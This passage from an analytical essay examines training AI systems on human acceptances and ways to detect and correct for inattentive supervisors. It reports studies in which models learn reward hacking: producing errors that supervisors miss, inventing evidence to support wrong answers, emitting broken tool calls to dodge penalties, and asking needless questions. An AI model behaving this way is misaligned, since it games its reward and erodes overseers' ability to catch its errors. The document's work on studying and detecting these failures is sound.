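So far the developer has only copied what supervisors accepted. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it searches for whatever they accept most often. If a supervisor accepts every good proposal, then

chance of acceptance = 1 − (error rate × catch rate)

A system retrained on acceptances can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer errors or by making errors that the supervisor is less likely to catch. Halving the share of errors the supervisor catches earns the same reward as halving the error rate.

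Suppose a coding agent can write a function in a plain style or a dense one. Its plain code is wrong 10% of the time and a programmer catches 60% of the errors, so she accepts 94% of it. Its dense code is wrong 20% of the time, but she catches only 10% of the errors and accepts 98%. Training on acceptance would favour the dense style, which is wrong twice as often. This would happen even if the algorithm had no information about the programmer's habits, because reinforcing what she accepted is enough.

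Rewarding acceptance can distort a system's proposals even when supervisors check everything. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *When to Show a Suggestion?* that the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. If each line of a seven-line function has an independent 90% chance of satisfying the programmer, she will accept the first line 90% of the time and the whole function 48% of the time. A system that maximises acceptance would offer her one line at a time.

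To test this, researchers trained a model to predict acceptance from the logs of 535 programmers who used GitHub Copilot. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every point, from its first token (a word or fragment of a word) to the end. For each solution, they recorded which piece the model rated most likely to be accepted. Every piece was correct up to the point where it was cut, so the ideal choice was the full solution.

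The lengths of the model's top-rated pieces were spread almost evenly when it was given only a description of the problem. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution, its top-rated piece fell within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems. For at least 40 of them, that piece was a single token.

The experiment shows a bias in a model of acceptance, but it does not show what would happen to a coding assistant after months of training. The model had learned only from Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, and no programmer saw the pieces it chose. A developer can reduce this bias by giving longer accepted suggestions a larger reward, but workflow pressure already favours long proposals, so the right adjustment is not obvious.

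### Whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a system trained for approval produces errors that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

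For programming, the researchers used a simpler reward, which the model earned when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They chose it because they had noticed that people checking a program usually tried two or three easy tests. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the trained model's programs 14 percentage points more often than the original model's, although the trained model's programs were barely more often correct. On problems that both models failed, the students approved the trained model's wrong programs 18 points more often. The trained model's programs were less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

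In a second task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer. After training with one reward model, the share of the model's wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%. The trained model sometimes invented evidence from the story to support a wrong answer.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw no story at all, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading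 behaviour disappeared.

This re-examination is partial, since Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had similar faults on a smaller scale. The code cut off roughly a third of the problems, and a limit on answer length may have encouraged dense programs. These faults cast doubt on the programming result, but Chandna and colleagues have not overturned it.

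The faulty version of the story task resembles a supervisor approving an agent's work after reading only its summary. A judge's inability to check the work can't fully explain why approval becomes dangerous, because when Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and kept the newer model, the model learned almost nothing and still did not become misleading.

They also distinguish feedback from paid annotators, the subject of the original experiment, from feedback from a product's users. They doubt the experiment shows much about annotators, but accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products. Workplace acceptances are more like user feedback. The most direct test would be to train a model on workplace acceptances and then measure the catch rate, but none of these experiments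 did this.

### Cursor's argument that users expose tricks

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, much as it trains its Tab model. Each cycle uses billions of tokens of user interactions and takes about five hours, including tests before release. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases where this training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Composer calls tools to read a programmer's files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with a broken tool call. An attempt at a hard task with valid calls often received a negative reward, but one with a broken call received no reward, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

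In the second, less obvious case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage unnecessary ones. Cursor changed the reward because the share of responses in which Composer edited any code would otherwise have fallen sharply.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but argue that this is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, while real users want to get things done and will notice when the agent isn't helping. Each trick then reveals a problem that can be fixed.

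The argument is strongest for faults that programmers quickly notice and dislike, such as code that won't run. They undo the edit or complain, usually within the hour in which Cursor collects its feedback. A comparison with real users supports this. After live training, 2.28% more of Composer's edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An edit may also stay because nobody has read it, but the fall in complaints suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

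Even when users can see a fault, their reactions help fix it only if someone uses them. Users could presumably see that a broken tool call had left their task unfinished, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions could not affect the reward. Jackson and colleagues say that they caught the unnecessary questions "through monitoring", and their evidence is a chart of how often Composer edited code. In that case, Cursor's staff found the problem by tracking a measure other than the reward.

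Users are even less likely to expose a fault they like. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that they tended to rate favourably the conversations that risked weakening people's ability to judge or act for themselves. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and they do not show how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, a developer who trained on such ratings could reinforce the problem without receiving any complaints.

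The argument also fails for faults that appear late or harm someone else. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and by then the system has already been rewarded for the edit. If an agent writes code that works but is hard to maintain, the programmer who accepted it may have moved to another project by the time her colleagues have to change it.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommendation system, makes a similar argument. It states that user feedback directly reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want. Training on user feedback increased the time people spent watching by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. It also removes one source of error, an imperfect model of the user that the system could exploit. But watch time doesn't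 measure whether people were glad they watched, so the test doesn't establish whether the feedback reflected their preferences.

Meta relies less on users' reactions when it trains the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that the main reward comes from trained annotators who compare replies, because signals from users remained noisy even after extensive filtering. The developers use predictions of whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help select training examples. Meta still aims to increase engagement, so the annotators' cleaner data doesn't necessarily protect users from replies that are engaging but bad for them.

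Cursor expects agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues think this will make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work. Her feedback does seem likely to be clearer about whether the work does what she asked. But several hours of work may contain hundreds of decisions, and she is unlikely to examine them all. If she runs the program, sees that it works and accepts everything, her approval will reward every decision, including any she would have refused.

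## How to detect acceptances that reflect no judgement

A developer who retrains on acceptances needs to know how many of them involved any judgement. An ordinary log doesn't contain this, but the developer can investigate by changing what some supervisors see, for example by planting an error, or by recording more about each response, such as how long it took.

### Planted errors

The developer puts a known error in a proposal, inserts the proposal at a random point among the ordinary ones, and records whether the supervisor refuses it. The software must stop the planted proposal from taking effect, and the developer must keep it out of the training data.

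If supervisors accept everything they don't examine, then

catch rate = *a* × (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the attention rate and *b* is the chance that a supervisor who examines an error accepts it anyway. The Claude Code testers' catch rate of 13.6% implies an *a* of about 0.15 if *b* is 0.1, but 0.27 if *b* is 0.5.

Planting both blatant and subtle errors helps to separate *a* from *b*. Anyone who examines a blatant error will refuse it, so the catch rate for blatant errors is roughly *a*. If a supervisor catches 60% of blatant errors and 20% of subtle ones, she examines about 60% of proposals and accepts two thirds of the subtle errors she examines. This assumes she is equally likely to examine both kinds, although a blatant error may draw her attention. The developer should also check how often she refuses good proposals, because someone who refuses a tenth of all proposals without reading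 them will catch a tenth of the planted errors by chance.

The number of plants needed to measure a catch rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

Estimating a catch rate of 15% to within 5 percentage points takes about 196 planted proposals. If one in every 50 proposals is planted, a single supervisor would have to review 9,800 proposals. Pooling results across supervisors is much faster, but a study with one planted proposal per person can't estimate any individual's catch rate.

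Airports have used planted errors for decades. Their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, then immediately tell the security officer whether she caught a projected item. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these projected images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years, to find out how many it takes to tell good officers from bad ones. At first, about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. By the last six months, 189 were needed, because most officers were catching nearly everything and their scores were close together.

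The airport also sent people through security with real hidden weapons 1,184 times, and officers who scored higher on the plants were more likely to find them. But officers found only 79% of the real weapons, a lower rate than for the plants. A catch rate from plants is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

### Whether supervisors learn to spot the plants

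Supervisors might learn to recognize planted errors and stop looking for others. The airport's officers had many chances to learn the planted images, because each officer saw an average of 345 every six months, drawn from two libraries of about 1,000 images. The airport replaced as little as a tenth of the images a year. The catch rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not separate real improvement from familiarity with the images.

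Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested a related worry, that officers spot projected items because they look fake. In about one in six images, the projected item lay at an odd angle to everything around it. When 83 officers searched 600 of the airport's images, with and without the projected item, they found these misaligned items more easily, but the effect was small. The researchers estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% if every item had lain naturally.

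Easy hiding places mattered more, since the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points when Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags. The equivalent mistake with a coding agent would be to plant errors only in short, tidy changes. A developer could instead reuse real mistakes by the system that someone discovered later, put them in proposals of ordinary difficulty, and retire each one after a few uses.

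Planting errors also makes people look harder, because they miss fewer errors when errors are more common (the prevalence effect). This is one reason airports plant test items in baggage scans. If a developer plants errors for one month and then stops, the catch rate from that month will probably be higher than the true rate for the next.

A low catch rate shows that judgement is missing but not why, because deference, fatigue and workflow pressure can all lower it. To help identify fatigue, the developer could plant several errors at random points in each supervisor's session and compare that supervisor's catch rate at different times, which the Claude Code study could not do.

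### Withheld proposals and first judgements

In another test, the developer records the system's proposal but hides it from the supervisor in a random share of cases. Suppose supervisors give the same answer as the system in 68% of cases when its proposal is hidden and 95% when they can see it. Seeing the proposal then cuts disagreement from 32% to 5%. If seeing it never makes supervisors reject an answer they would have reached alone, it changed their decision in 84% (27/32) of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed.

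That figure includes people who deferred, people who wanted to save effort and people who were rightly convinced by the proposal. The test also works better for labels and measurements than for code, because a programmer who sees no proposal has to write the function herself, and two correct functions may look very different.

A more precise version asks for the supervisor's judgement first and shows her the advice afterwards. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, used this design with 1,096 online workers. Each estimated, for 50 real American defendants, the chance that the person would break the terms of release before trial. After each estimate, one group always saw an algorithm's figure and could revise their own. A second group saw it only for randomly chosen defendants, and a third never saw it. (Two further groups saw it when it was likely, or certain,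 to be more accurate than their own.)

The measure of how far the advice moved someone is

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The radiologist who moved from 9 mm to 7 mm after seeing the system's figure of 6 mm scores (7 − 9) / (6 − 9), or about 0.67. The measure becomes erratic when the first answer is already close to the advice. Someone who goes from 50% to 10% after seeing advice of 60% scores −4.

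Influence averaged 0.32 in the group that always saw the algorithm's figure and 0.77 in the group that saw it at random. Within the second group, people who received advice less often followed it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. This effect may explain the gap between the groups, though their experiment can't confirm that. Hiding many proposals could therefore make supervisors defer more to the ones they still see, so a developer should hide only a few.

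High influence is a fault only when the advice is worse than the person's first answer, so those are the cases to look for. Using data from an earlier experiment, Noti and Chen found that in 36% of cases, people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's. In about a third of those cases, people made their estimates worse after seeing the algorithm's.

First judgements can also become less independent over time. People who never saw the algorithm's figures put the risk at zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave a figure of zero, and people who always saw its advice almost stopped giving zero in their first estimates. They made each first estimate before seeing the advice for that defendant, but they had already seen its advice for dozens of others. A developer who looked only at first judgements might mistake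 the growing agreement for independent confirmation. Comparing them with the judgements of people who have never used the system would reveal this change.

Asking the supervisor for a judgement first also weakens the effect of time pressure, as it did in the alien-medicine puzzles, so the test underestimates how often a busy supervisor goes along with the system.

### Repeated items

If a supervisor judges the same proposal twice and gives different answers, at least one answer probably doesn't reflect a stable preference. Ou, Buschek and colleagues came across this problem by accident in *The Human in the Infinite Loop* (2022). They built a system that simplifies 3D models by removing polygons, the small flat faces that make up a model's surface. The system showed an artist four versions, collected ratings from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and used the ratings to produce four new versions.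 Two professional artists used it for three months.

The two artists asked the system to learn from their ratings 134 times, and only 16 of those attempts ended with a model the artist was satisfied with. The artists' final ratings differed from their earlier ones. In one round, one artist gave two identical models a 4 and a 1. He told the researchers that his ratings depended heavily on what he had just seen, that he tended to give one model in each round a terrible rating, and that he sometimes changed his goal partway through. The other artist gave a 5 to a wheel with broken geometry at the back, because the software had shown it from the front.

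Ou and colleagues suggest occasionally showing earlier results again to check for consistency, but they point out that this assumes stable preferences. An artist who has since decided that appearance matters more than file size should rate the same model differently.

Repeating proposals to see whether a supervisor answers consistently is a weak test of her acceptances unless the developer chooses the right proposals to repeat. A supervisor who accepts 97% of proposals at random will give the same answer twice 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The developer can learn more by repeating the proposals she refused. She would refuse only 3 in 100 of them again if her refusals were random, but should refuse most of them again if she had judged them. If she refuses them in the morning but accepts them late in the day, fatigue is a likely reason.

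Someone who always defers will accept the same proposal every time, so detecting her requires repeating a case with the opposite proposal. If the system proposes "nodule" for a scan in March and "clear" for the same scan in May, and the trainee radiologist signs both, she is deferring to the system. One of those proposals is wrong, so this test needs the same safeguards as other planted errors.

### Response times

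Response times are easy to record, and they can show that a supervisor accepted a proposal too quickly to have read all of it. If nobody can read more than ten words a second, a supervisor who accepts a 300-word email in under 30 seconds hasn't read the whole email by then. If 40% of her acceptances are faster than this limit, she read the whole proposal before accepting it in at most 60% of cases. The true share may be much lower, since a long pause can also mean that she was on the phone. However, she may have checked some proposals after accepting them, as some of the Copilot users did.

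A minimum review time based on the average reader can throw out an expert's work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read pairs of stories totalling about 1,000 words and rated them on six scales. One annotator's median time was 418 seconds a pair and another's was 108, which is more than nine words a second. The study attributes the fast times to training in reading large amounts of literature quickly, and notes that the pace stayed steady. Comparing each supervisor with her own usual pace avoids excluding fast experts, although someone who speeds up during a session may be learning the task rather than tiring of it.

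People also make real judgements without reading everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text in a comparison task so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over words to read them. They often skipped the ends of answers, especially those they went on to reject. Annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much as those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues note that low coverage can mean carelessness or an easy case. A quick refusal may therefore deserve more trust than a quick acceptance, because one bad sentence is enough to refuse an email, but accepting it on its merits means checking the rest.

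Other research instead assumes that a fast choice suggests a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough, and she reaches that point sooner when her preference is stronger. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) and *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) both use this relationship to learn more from each choice. Both assume that the person is weighing the options. Applied to an acceptance log, their methods would treat a half-second click on a 40-line change as a sign of strong preference and give the most weight to the least considered responses.

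Response time is an unreliable signal even among paid raters. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, because people differ in speed. With simulated response times, the method matched the standard one using 61–83% of the data. Real response times, from comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, obscured the signal.

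A developer could first use a different test to decide whose response times are meaningful. Before modelling response times, *Beyond Labels* (2026) asked some questions with an unambiguous answer and excluded anyone who got even one wrong.

### Later reversals

The developer can also follow each accepted proposal for a fixed period and count how often someone edits it, reverts it or complains about it. This requires no deception and no extra work from the supervisor. It also picks up differences in attention. The Copilot users later edited a much larger share of the suggestions they had accepted before checking than of those they had checked first.

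When a supervisor reverses a decision they had accepted, the timing may suggest why they accepted it. A supervisor who knowingly accepted a poor fix to meet a deadline may replace it the week after, and one who was tired may notice the error the next morning. One who trusted the system has no reason to look again until something breaks.

Reversals reveal only the errors that somebody notices. If 10% of accepted changes are wrong and people discover 30% of those within a month, the reversal rate is 3%, the same as if 3% were wrong and people discovered them all. A reversed change also may not have been wrong, since a programmer may delete good code because the customer changed their mind.

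### Asking for a reason

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people judge suggestions better when they have to explain each decision. Students in a university data science course each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misread what a result would mean, or proposed the wrong document structure.

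The main comparison involved 129 students, assigned at random. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other also had to write a brief reason for every decision:

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The fall in acceptance of flawed suggestions is clear. The small rise in acceptance of sound ones could be chance, and so could the fall in students who accepted everything, though chance is a less plausible explanation there. Without reasons, an acceptance was 1.25 times as likely for a sound suggestion as for a flawed one, and with reasons it was 2.1 times as likely. The ratio for refusals rose even more. A refusal was 1.8 times as likely for a flawed suggestion as for a sound one without reasons, and 4.2 times as likely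 with them.

Students who accepted everything also decided faster. In the group without reasons, they took a median of 53 seconds over all eight suggestions, while the others took 121. Requiring a separate click for each suggestion didn't seem to help by itself, because in a third group that could accept the whole list at once, 32% did so.

The experiment can't show that giving reasons made the difference. Students may have done better just because writing made them spend longer on each suggestion. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reply that a hint alone should have made students reject more sound suggestions too, which didn't happen. To separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time, they propose adding a group that writes something equally long but unrelated to the quality of the suggestion.

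A developer could test for this by asking supervisors to give reasons for their decisions on a random share of proposals and measuring how far the acceptance rate falls. A fall would show that supervisors accept some proposals they would refuse on further thought, whatever led them to accept. The developer would need to ask for reasons for acceptances as well as refusals, because asking only for reasons to refuse would make refusing more work and add pressure to accept.

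The students' reasons are less reliable than they look. Many justified accepting a flawed suggestion with a phrase like "it's reasonable", or repeated the benefits claimed in the suggestion. Some pasted the same words into every box. Of those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. More objected that it contradicted their argument, which would have been a poor reason to reject a real theory.

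### Whether staff have to agree to covert tests

Planted errors involve deceiving people at work, and an employee can't easily say no to her employer. The usual compromise is to tell people that they will be tested but not which items are tests. The airport's officers knew they were being monitored with planted images, and Anthropic took a similar approach with its testers.

Telling people may make them more careful, which would raise the catch rate. This is a problem for a one-off study but less of one for a permanent programme, where the announcement becomes part of the job and the catch rate is measured under normal working conditions.

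Consent to being tested also doesn't settle how the employer may use the results. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores, and European rules require extra training for anyone below a threshold. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 plants per officer in the first six months of their data and 728 in the last six, more than any officer saw. A developer deciding how far to trust a log doesn't need individual scores. Reporting only group results would protect staff and probably make them more willing to take part.

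The tests must also be harmless to everyone else. An airport officer who spots a planted gun has to inspect the bag again without it, in case the fake distracted her from a real one. A hospital that plants a false finding would have to remove it before it reached the patient's record, even if the doctor had signed it.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different pattern across the tests. These are predictions from how the causes work, and few of them have been tested on real acceptance logs:

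| Test | Deference | Fatigue | Workflow pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Misses throughout the session | Misses increase as proposals accumulate | Misses increase when refusing costs more |
| Withheld proposals | Careful answers that often differ from the system's | Answers get worse late in the session | Answers differ from proposals she would have accepted |
| Judgement first, advice second | Large moves towards the advice, even when it is wrong | Careless first answers late in the session | Small moves, since she already has an answer |
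| Repeated items | Accepts opposite proposals for the same case | Refuses early, accepts late | Refuses when she has time, accepts near a deadline |
| Response times | Often normal | Get shorter during the session | Short near deadlines |
| Later reversals | Few until something fails | After a rest | After the deadline |
| Written reasons | Repeat the system's argument | Vague or copied | May mention the time saved |

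A developer can distinguish deference from fatigue by planting errors at random points in a session and recording the supervisor's own answers before she sees the system's. A supervisor who defers gives sound answers of her own but misses as many planted errors in her first ten minutes as in her last. A tired supervisor catches more planted errors early in the session, and her own answers get worse as her catch rate falls.

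To distinguish deference from workflow pressure, the developer can plant errors in proposals and, for a random share of them, ensure that refusing creates no extra work for the supervisor, for example by having a colleague do the replacement work. Her catch rate will rise sharply on those proposals if she had been noticing errors and accepting them to save time, but it will hardly change if she trusted the system. Varying what happens when a supervisor does nothing, as in the pension studies, can also identify those who merely go along with the default.

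Fatigue and workflow pressure are harder to separate because deadlines often come at the end of a long day. The developer would have to vary both, giving some supervisors a break, some penalty-free refusals, some both and some neither. If the catch rate is near 15%, measuring it to within 5 points takes about 196 planted cases per group, or 784 in total. If penalty-free refusals raise the rate to 50%, each group that has them needs about 385. Even then, the developer would know the difference between any two groups only to within about 7 points.

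## How to correct the learning

A developer who has estimated the attention rate, *a*, for example from planted errors, can use it to correct the acceptance rate. If supervisors accept everything they don't examine, the acceptance rate is the unexamined share, 1 − *a*, plus the share they examine and approve. The approval rate among examined proposals is therefore

true approval = (acceptance rate − (1 − *a*)) / *a*

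Suppose a supervisor accepts 94% of proposals and examines 15%. The formula gives an approval rate of (0.94 − 0.85) / 0.15 = 60% among the proposals she examines. Of every 100 proposals, she examined 15 and refused 6, so she approved 9 of the 15. With the same log, the result is 70% if she examines 20% of proposals and 40% if she examines 10%. An error of five points in the attention rate therefore changes the result by 10 to 20 points, and a larger log does not reduce this effect.

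Dividing by *a* also increases sampling error, multiplying the variance by 1/*a*², which is about 44 when *a* is 0.15. With 1,000 logged proposals, the margin of error is about ±1.5 percentage points on the 94% and about ±10 points on the 60%.

Training algorithms need a value for each response, which the same formula gives. An acceptance normally counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. After correction with *a* = 0.15, an acceptance still counts as 1, but a refusal counts as −0.85 / 0.15, or −5.67. In the earlier Cursor example, where programmers accepted 20% of suggestions by reflex, a refusal would count as −0.25. The batch of 25 acceptances and 75 refusals would then average 6.25%, the share that attentive programmers accepted, and the model would again learn to hold such suggestions back.

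The large negative values make the estimates unstable for rare kinds of proposal. If the supervisor has seen a kind only 20 times, one extra refusal lowers that kind's estimated approval by 33 points.

### When attention depends on the proposal

The formula assumes that the supervisor would have refused unexamined proposals at the same rate as examined ones. Here are three supervisors who each see 1,000 proposals, examine 150 and refuse 60. They never make a mistake about a proposal they examine:

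| | Bad proposals examined | Good proposals examined | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals stand out | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% |
| Attention is unrelated to quality | 60 of 400 | 90 of 600 | 60% |
| Bad proposals look convincing | 60 of 600 | 90 of 400 | 40% |

All three have an acceptance rate of 94% and an attention rate of 15%, so the formula gives 60% each time.

The catch rate is more useful here because dividing the refusal rate by it gives the share of proposals that are bad. That share is 6% / 60% = 10% for the supervisor who notices bad proposals easily and 6% / 10% = 60% for the one who usually misses them. This works only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as the system's real ones and the supervisor doesn't refuse good proposals.

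Even a few reflexive refusals can make the calculated approval rate much too low. If the supervisor with *a* = 0.15 refuses 5% of the proposals she hasn't read, her true approval rate is 88%, not 60%.

The attention-rate formula corrects for fatigue when fatigue means not reading. It doesn't correct for deference or workflow pressure, because it counts a supervisor who reads a proposal and accepts it out of trust or haste as having approved it. Dividing by the catch rate accounts for those errors, provided she treats planted errors the same way, but it can't identify which of her acceptances were wrong.

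### Trust in search results

Search engines that learn from clicks have a similar problem. People are less likely to look at results further down the page, which researchers call position bias. They also show trust bias, a form of deference in which they click highly ranked results they would otherwise judge irrelevant because they trust the engine to put the best results first.

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, modelled both with data from Google's search services for Gmail and Google Drive. In their model, the chance of a click at a given rank is

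chance of a click = *α* × relevance + *β*

Relevance is the chance that the searcher wants the result, *β* is the chance that they click an irrelevant result at that rank, and *α* is how much that chance rises if the result is relevant. The acceptance formula has the same form, with *α* = *a* and *β* = 1 − *a*.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the biases from ordinary click logs. Their algorithm estimates which results were relevant, uses this to estimate the bias at each rank, then updates the relevance estimates and repeats. They found that most misleading clicks were on irrelevant results near the top, while people judged relevant results fairly accurately even lower down. In live tests, ranking models that corrected for trust as well as position did better than models that corrected only for position.

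Their correction still consisted of giving some clicks more weight than others. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved that no such reweighting can remove trust bias in general, and that the solution is to subtract *β* before dividing by *α*.

In their simulation settings with strong trust, people click the top result 65% of the time if it is useless and 98% of the time if it is relevant. For the second result, which they look at half the time, the figures are 16.25% and 48.5%. If the top result is useless and 40% of searchers want the second, the useless result gets clicks 65% of the time and the better one 29%. Dividing by the chance that people looked raises the better result to 58%, still below the useless one. Subtracting each result's *β* and dividing by its *α* gives the correct values, 0% for the useless result and 40%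 for the better one.

The same figures show why weights alone fail. The weights should make the click rates equal for two equally relevant results. Clicks in second place need four times the weight of clicks at the top if both results are useless (65 / 16.25), but only about twice the weight if both are perfect (98 / 48.5). To choose the weights, the developer would already have to know how relevant the results were, which is what the developer was trying to learn from the clicks.

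The same point applies when attention differs between the periods in which acceptances are collected. Suppose programmers accept 80% of one kind of edit, which appears early in a session when *a* is 0.6, and 94% of another kind, which appears late when *a* is 0.15. The corrected approval rates are 67% and 60%, so the programmers prefer the kind of edit they accept less often.

Vardasbi and colleagues tested their method with up to 8 million simulated clicks on two public collections of expert-graded search results. With more than a million clicks, it beat every other correction they tried. When position bias was mild, it came close to a model trained on the experts' grades. With few clicks, it matched the others or did slightly worse, probably because of its higher variance. It also tolerated rough estimates of the bias. An accurate *β* seemed to matter more than an accurate *α*, because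 an error that scales every *α* equally doesn't change the order of the results. With acceptances, both numbers come from *a*, so an error in *a* distorts both.

These models assume that trust depends only on a result's rank. The equivalent assumption for an approval log would be that trust depends only on one feature of the proposal, for example how late in the session it arrives. That assumption is false if a programmer trusts an agent to write tests but not to touch a database.

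### What happened with real clicks

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a click model's parameters can be recovered only if the same results sometimes appear in different positions, often enough to link every position to the others. A developer correcting acceptance data for fatigue would similarly need supervisors to see some kinds of proposal both when they are fresh and when they are tired. Otherwise a bad kind of proposal that supervisors see only when they are tired could look the same as a good one.

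Most tests of these corrections use simulated clicks. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) used them and found that newer methods did substantially better than a standard position correction when trust was moderately strong. Results with real users are less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested corrections on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The full dataset covers 1.2 billion search sessions and includes experts' grades for results on about 7,000 queries. The logs showed clear position bias, so the corrections should have helped. They made the models better at predicting clicks but did not reliably improve the rankings as judged by the experts' grades. The choice of training objective and input features made a much larger difference.

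Hager and colleagues tested corrections only for position, not for trust, and experts may want different results from ordinary searchers. Still, a developer who corrects an acceptance log should test the new system against considered judgements as well as the next month's acceptances.

### Reactions that teach nothing

A developer can also avoid counting weak evidence as approval. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied a small language model that shopped online for simulated users during the day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model had classified as successful based on the users' reactions.

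An early version of this reader scored politeness as approval. In one case, the shopping model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt full marks. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night. In those runs, it had almost stopped buying anything by the next day and never recovered.

Kongsilp's next version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, moving on to another request and thanks for the effort don't count, so the model learns nothing from them. On recorded reactions, this version classified only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

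The shopping model scored 13 out of 100 at the start. After two weeks with the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on the true outcomes. The fifth had fallen to zero after learning from one misread give-up on its first night. By day 60 the four good runs had declined to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of the attempts they learned from were still genuine successes. They were learning from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the runs trained on true outcomes. Having so few attempts to learn from may have caused the decline, but some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer, and Kongsilp leaves the question open.

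In a second task, the model handled customer service for airlines and shops. The simulated customers could not see whether it had really changed their bookings or orders. They thanked it sincerely and the reader understood them correctly, but 80% of the attempts the reader approved were failures. After 30 days, the larger of the two models completed only 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so false approvals explain only part of the fall.

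A strict reading of reactions therefore protects against politeness and silence, but not against deference, because a supervisor who trusts a wrong answer can approve it clearly and sincerely.

### How Qwen labels its users' replies

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) applies a similar rule to real conversations. *The Verification Horizon* describes about 125,000 conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. An AI model labelled each reply from an engineer as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous turn.

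An unrelated new request is neutral under these rules, and so is "okay, next step", because "okay" may only mark a transition. "Okay" is positive if the engineer then uses what the assistant produced. A reply with both praise and a complaint about an error is negative. When the evidence is unclear, the labelling model should lean towards neutral. Of the replies after each conversation's opening request, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

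If every reply without a complaint had counted as approval, the approval rate would have been about 80%. Among replies with a clear verdict, the rate was only 15%. Neither figure measures satisfaction, since engineers usually speak up only when the work isn't good.

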